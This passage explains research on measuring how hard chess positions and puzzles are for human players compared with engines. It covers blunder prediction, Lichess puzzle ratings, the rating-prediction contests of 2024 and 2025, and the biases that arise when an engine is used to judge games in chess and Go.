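McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, based on Stockfish's score. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time when it received only the board, and 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's score. The researchers added these inputs all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the ratings helped.

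Predicting what a group would do was easier. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players had blundered. Averaging over many players removes some of the randomness in individual choices. But positions rarely recur in the middle of a game, so the test positions came almost entirely from openings and endgames.

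### Turning predicted moves into a measure of difficulty

A move predictor can show which mistakes to expect, as well as how likely a mistake is. To get a measure of difficulty from it, add up the probabilities it gives to all the moves that lose the game. This sum is the expected error:

expected error = the sum of p(m) over all losing moves m,

where p(m) is the probability that a player of the chosen rating will play m.

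Here is an invented position that is a draw with correct play:

| Move | Result with correct play | Probability at 1,100 | Probability at 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | Loss | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Give check | Loss | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Retreat the knight | Draw | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Move the king | Draw | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| All other moves | Loss | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The model predicts that 70% of players rated 1,100 (0.46 + 0.14 + 0.10) and 28% of players rated 1,900 (0.17 + 0.06 + 0.05) will choose a losing move. Each of these mistakes turns a draw into a loss, a difference of half a point, so the weaker group would lose an average of 0.35 points and the stronger group 0.14.

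An engine that finds the draw will evaluate the position as 0.00, whoever is playing. It would also give 0.00 to a second position in which the opponent has just taken a queen and every move except recapturing loses. If players rated 1,100 recapture 97% of the time, their expected error there is only 0.03. Counting losing moves to measure difficulty, as Anderson and colleagues did with endgames, would make the second position look harder than the first.

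An engine's score can also hide such differences in real games. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports positions that engines rate as equal but where one side does better in human games, and the pattern held in separate groups of players. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, examined the engine's main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Most players below expert level struggled when this line offered several reasonable choices instead of forced moves, especially when neither side was more than a pawn ahead.

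Expected error is accurate only if the losing moves are identified correctly. An engine that misjudges a fortress could label the moves wrongly, so the labels for positions that an engine misjudges should come from a tablebase or a proof.

The probabilities may be wrong too. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that their move predictors were far worse at predicting blunders than networks they had built for that task. They don't give figures, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Dziwniel and Lu's model came close to the human blunder rate on average, but it could overestimate the danger in some positions and underestimate it in others. The best check would be to compare the expected error with how often real players go wrong in the same position.

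Allie's predictions are least certain in the strange positions that trick engines, because human games contain so few of them. Zhang and colleagues found that its first choice was legal in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, but a legal move may not be one a person would choose. Most of the training games are also fast online games, and players who misjudge a fortress in a few seconds of blitz may find it easy with ten minutes to think.

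### Predicting a mistake without explaining it

A model can predict a beginner's blunder through a different process from the one that led the beginner to make it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. It examines whether setting a low rating removes information from the network, such as the fact that a piece is under attack, or changes how the network uses that information.

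Researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess ideas, including threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king, in the activations of a network trained to predict human moves. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities, making a separate version for each of 71 ideas. At rating settings below 1,200, this raised the rate at which the network chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%.

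A layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting did nearly as well, at 80.0%. The network therefore still contained the information needed for the best move when it predicted the blunder. The test covered only ideas that can be read from the current position, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of long plans.

One beginner may blunder because they never noticed the threat, another may make the same mistake because they miscalculated the reply, and a third because they moved too quickly. Maia-2 could assign the mistake the same probability in all three cases, so finding the cause would still require asking the players or testing them on related positions.

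## Comparing what is hard for people and for engines, 2024 to 2026

Lichess' chess puzzle results are a more direct record of what people find hard. People were making three million attempts a day when Lichess introduced its current puzzle system, according to its *New Puzzles are here!* By July 2026, Lichess offered more than six million puzzles.

### How a puzzle gets its rating

Lichess treats each attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle. Its rating system, Glicko-2, works much like Elo but also tracks a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain each rating is. A new puzzle starts at 1,500 with a large deviation, so its first few results change its rating a lot.

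Puzzle ratings rank difficulty better than solve rates do, because stronger players tend to get harder puzzles. If players rated 1,200 solve one puzzle half the time and players rated 2,200 solve a harder one half the time, the solve rates are equal, but the puzzles' ratings will settle near 1,200 and 2,200.

The difficulty order is less reliable for puzzles with similar ratings. Miłosz and Kapusta (2024) found in *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* that most Lichess puzzles had a rating deviation between 80 and 90. If two such puzzles are 100 points apart, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the lower-rated one is really harder. A single rating also hides any differences between groups of players, such as those Anderson and colleagues found in endgames.

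### Two contests to predict the ratings

A chess puzzle needs many attempts before its rating is reliable. In 2024 and 2025, two computer science conferences held contests to predict these ratings without using data from attempts. Almost a hundred teams entered the first, according to Lichess' *AI research for better puzzles*, and 42 entered the second, according to FedCSIS, the conference that held it.

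The programs received each puzzle's position and solution, so they only had to estimate its difficulty. In 2025 they could train on about 4.5 million Lichess puzzles and had to predict the ratings of more than 2,200 others. Those ratings were based on volunteers' attempts at the puzzles on a separate website.

The organisers scored the programs by mean squared error. If a program is wrong by 100 rating points on one puzzle and 300 on another, its score is (10,000 + 90,000) / 2 = 50,000. The square root, about 224, is a typical error in rating points.

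Sebastian Björkqvist won in 2025 with a score of 52,311, which corresponds to a typical error of 229 points. The next two teams scored 54,377 and 55,938. If a puzzle's true rating is 229 points lower than predicted, players expected to solve it half the time will solve it about 79% of the time.

The 2024 winners had a lower score of 49,100 on that year's preliminary test, but many of the test's puzzles had received so few attempts that their ratings were still close to 1,500, as Zyśko, Ślęzak and colleagues explain in *FedCSIS 2025 knowledgepit.ai Competition*. For 2025, the organisers recruited more solvers and gave them the least-attempted puzzles first. Woodruff, Imbing and Cognetta report in *The bread emoji Team's Submission* that the program that won in 2024 scored 64,100 on the improved test. The old test had probably made prediction look easier than it was.

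Even in 2025, teams could improve their scores by guessing how widely the test ratings were spread. Björkqvist pulled all his predictions towards 1,600, because puzzles with few attempts rarely reach extreme ratings. With a scaling factor of 0.8, for example, a prediction of 2,400 becomes 2,240. This scaling can lower the squared error without changing the order of the puzzles, so a better contest score doesn't always mean a better ranking of puzzles by difficulty.

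The programs made larger errors on puzzles rated below 1,000 or above 2,400. The organisers asked teams to mark the 10% of puzzles where they expected their predictions to be worst, then replaced those predictions with the true ratings. The team that did best at this still had a remaining squared error 43% higher than if it had marked the puzzles with its largest errors.

### What the winning program relied on

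Björkqvist, in *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles*, describes how he retrained Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at different ratings, to predict puzzle ratings instead. A second model combined its predictions with two other kinds of information:

- **Hand-made features** include the length of the solution, the number of legal moves and whether the right move is a check.
- **Engine features** are mostly the probabilities that Leela and the original Maia networks give the solution moves without searching. Others record whether Stockfish finds the solution within various search limits.

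A final model then combined many versions of the first two. Björkqvist tested the parts on 50,000 Lichess puzzles:

| Version | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35,400 | 188 |
| Second model, all features | 36,400 | 191 |
| Second model without hand-made features | 36,800 | 192 |
| Second model without engine features | 37,300 | 193 |
| Retrained Maia-2 alone | 40,800 | 202 |
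| Second model without retrained Maia-2 | 52,600 | 229 |

Removing the retrained Maia-2 raised the second model's squared error by 45%, while removing the engine features raised it by only 2.5%. This doesn't prove that training on human games accounted for most of the improvement, because the version without the retrained network still had the original Maia networks' probabilities and the standard Maia-2's estimates of how often players would solve each puzzle. Much of the gain probably came from retraining on millions of puzzle ratings. The test also removed all the engine features together, so it doesn't show how much Leela and Stockfish each contributed.

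Woodruff and colleagues give a more direct comparison from their 2024 program. They built one version on a Maia network, trained on the moves of players rated about 1,300, and another on a small Leela network, trained to win. On Lichess puzzles, the Maia version had a squared error of 56,500, modestly better than the Leela version's 65,500.

The full system's typical error on Lichess puzzles is 188 points, compared with about 543 for guessing the average rating every time. If the puzzle ratings themselves have a deviation of 85 points, that uncertainty would account for only about a fifth of the system's squared error.

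### Moves that people call brilliant

Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) used the gap between people and engines to predict which moves people will find brilliant. For *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, they collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant with two exclamation marks, and about 6,000 other annotated moves. They searched each position with Leela and with a Maia network for players rated about 1,900, using five search sizes from 10 to 100,000 nodes. They then trained a network on features of the search trees.

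It classified moves with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model that used only the two engines' estimates of the winning chances after their longest searches reached 61%. Brilliant moves tended to look poor in a small search and better in a larger one.

Zaidi and Guerzhoy also changed Maia's evaluation of each move to a guaranteed loss while leaving Leela's unchanged. This raised the network's estimated probability that the move was brilliant by an average of about 2.6 percentage points. The increase is small, but it fits the idea that people admire strong moves that a weaker player would reject.

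The accuracy figure gives brilliant and ordinary moves equal weight, but brilliant moves are rare in real games. The network recognised 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly labelled 15% of the others as brilliant. If one move in a hundred were brilliant, fewer than 5% of the moves it labelled brilliant would be correct.

### Generating counterintuitive puzzles

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used changes in Stockfish's search to create new puzzles. They trained a network to generate positions like those in Lichess puzzles, then rewarded it for positions with a single good solution and a high score for being counterintuitive.

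That score depends mainly on how deep Stockfish has to search before it first finds the solution. The score falls slightly if the solution starts with a capture. The researchers chose this formula by testing many combinations of engine measurements on positions they had sorted by hand as counterintuitive or ordinary.

The training raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%. The share was 2.1% among Lichess puzzles, although Lichess had already selected them for having a single solution.

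Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of several sources from 0 to 3. For counterintuitiveness, the automatically selected new puzzles averaged 1.98, Lichess puzzles 1.70 and puzzles from chess books 2.05. All the puzzles had passed the engine tests, so the lower score for Lichess puzzles shows that people noticed something the tests did not detect. With so few puzzles, the difference between the new puzzles and those from books could easily be due to chance.

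The network also earned rewards without making better puzzles, by repeatedly producing the same position or adding extra queens. Some positions let the defender give pointless checks, which made them harder for the engine without making the idea more interesting. This is much like the horizon effect, in which delaying moves push an important event beyond the end of the search.

Feng and colleagues also compared several scores with the ratings of about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The score they used for training had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings. Another score reached 0.41, although it mostly used simple facts such as whether the solution was a capture or a check. How long Stockfish takes to find a move is therefore a weak guide to how hard people find it.

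For other kinds of program, the order of difficulty may be closer to the human one. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, found that general-purpose language models solved fewer puzzles as the Lichess rating rose. But the puzzles rated above 2,000 took three to five moves, while the easier ones took one or two, and a model had to get every move right. A model that finds each move 80% of the time would solve 80% of one-move puzzles but only 33% of five-move puzzles, even if the moves were equally hard.

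### Ranking six positions

This invented example shows how to rank positions by difficulty for people and for an engine, and then compare the two rankings. For each position, the table gives the puzzle rating and the number of nodes the engine searches before it settles on the right move.

| Position | Puzzle rating | Human rank | Nodes needed | Engine rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
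| A | 900 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1,200 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1,500 | 3 | 20,000 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1,800 | 4 | 8,000 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2,100 | 5 | 90,000 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 2,500 | 6 | 400,000 | 6 | 0 |

If d is the difference between a position's two ranks and n is the number of positions, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The positions that are harder for people are mostly harder for the engine too.

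B could instead be a fortress that also has a puzzle rating of 1,200. One pawn move seals the board and saves the game, but the engine still ranks another move first after searching a billion nodes.

| Position | Human rank | Engine rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fortress | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The sum rises to 22 and the correlation falls to 1 − 132/210, or about 0.37. The comparison doesn't depend on how many nodes the engine would eventually need, as long as it needs more than for any other position.

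One fortress has this much effect only because the set is small. Among 1,000 positions, one that people ranked 200th and the engine ranked last would lower the correlation by about 0.004. A high overall correlation can therefore hide a blind spot, just as a high Elo rating can. The positions with the largest differences in rank are more informative, especially if they share a recognisable feature.

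The result also depends on how researchers measure engine difficulty. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) uses the number of nodes Stockfish needs to reach a search depth of 24, whether or not it has found the best move. A blocked position has few legal moves, so the engine can reach that depth after searching few nodes. The fortress might therefore be one of the easiest positions in the set by this measure.

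### Why puzzle sets hide blind spots

Repeating this comparison with Lichess puzzles would probably not turn up the fortress, because Lichess finds its puzzles by searching positions from real games with Stockfish, using 40 million nodes for each. Except for checkmates in one, every move in the solution must be the only good one according to Stockfish.

This excludes most positions where Stockfish is badly wrong. If it evaluates many moves as winning against a fortress, it won't find a unique solution. Lichess has puzzles in which the player must reach an equal position, but only where Stockfish evaluates that position as equal. In the worked example, leaving out the fortress would give a correlation of 0.90 for the other five positions, and the blind spot would disappear from the results.

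A position that an engine misjudges could also become a puzzle with the wrong solution. People who played the correct move would then be marked wrong, and the puzzle's rating would rise, making a position that people find easy look hard.

Zahavy and colleagues' tests show that ordinary puzzles reveal little about an engine's weaknesses. Cutting the time per position from 20 minutes to two lowered engines' scores on the Lichess set by only one or two percentage points. They reported a drop of five to ten points on the harder Challenge, Penrose and Hard Talkchess sets.

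Puzzles also differ from most decisions people face in games. Only 4.3% of positions from ordinary games have a single good solution by Feng and colleagues' test, which is looser than Lichess's. Neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn in about two-thirds of the positions Barthelemy studied, whereas most puzzles have a winning solution.

The contest programs learned from puzzles selected in this way, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would predict the difficulty of fortresses for people. A test would require positions whose results people have proved without relying on an engine's evaluation, and enough attempts by players to rate each position.

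### When an engine is the judge

Researchers often count a player's mistakes by comparing each move with an engine's choice, but this misses any mistake the engine would also make. If they used KataGo to check a game in which another program built a doomed ring of stones, they might find no error until just before the capture. KataGo might even mark the attacker's winning moves as mistakes, because it would evaluate the group they were helping as dead.

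In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo with 1,000 visits per position to judge 200 recent professional games and 200 games between Go programs of amateur to superhuman strength. They counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points compared with KataGo's choice. KataGo wasn't one of the players, but they warn that it may favour programs with a similar design and that certain groups of stones can mislead neural networks.

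In the first results, the programs seemed to play much worse than the professionals, with an error rate of 0.210 compared with 0.050. Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A program that is far ahead will give up points to make its win safer, which KataGo counts as an error. Programs that are far behind often play on with hopeless invasions, while professionals resign.

The researchers therefore cut off each game as soon as either side's estimated chance of winning rose above 90%. The programs' error rate fell to 0.021, while the professionals' fell only to 0.044, so the programs now appeared to make fewer than half as many errors as the professionals.

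However, the filter creates a different imbalance. Many of the program games became one-sided soon after the opening, while the professional games stayed close for longer. A larger share of the filtered program moves therefore comes from the opening, where professionals also make almost no errors. The professionals' error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near the end. Even if the two groups were equally accurate at every stage, the programs would have a lower average error rate.

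Cerioli and colleagues also compared the groups move by move, and the programs' error rate stayed low throughout. This suggests that the programs' advantage is real, at least as measured by KataGo, but the figures for later moves depend on the few program games that were still close.
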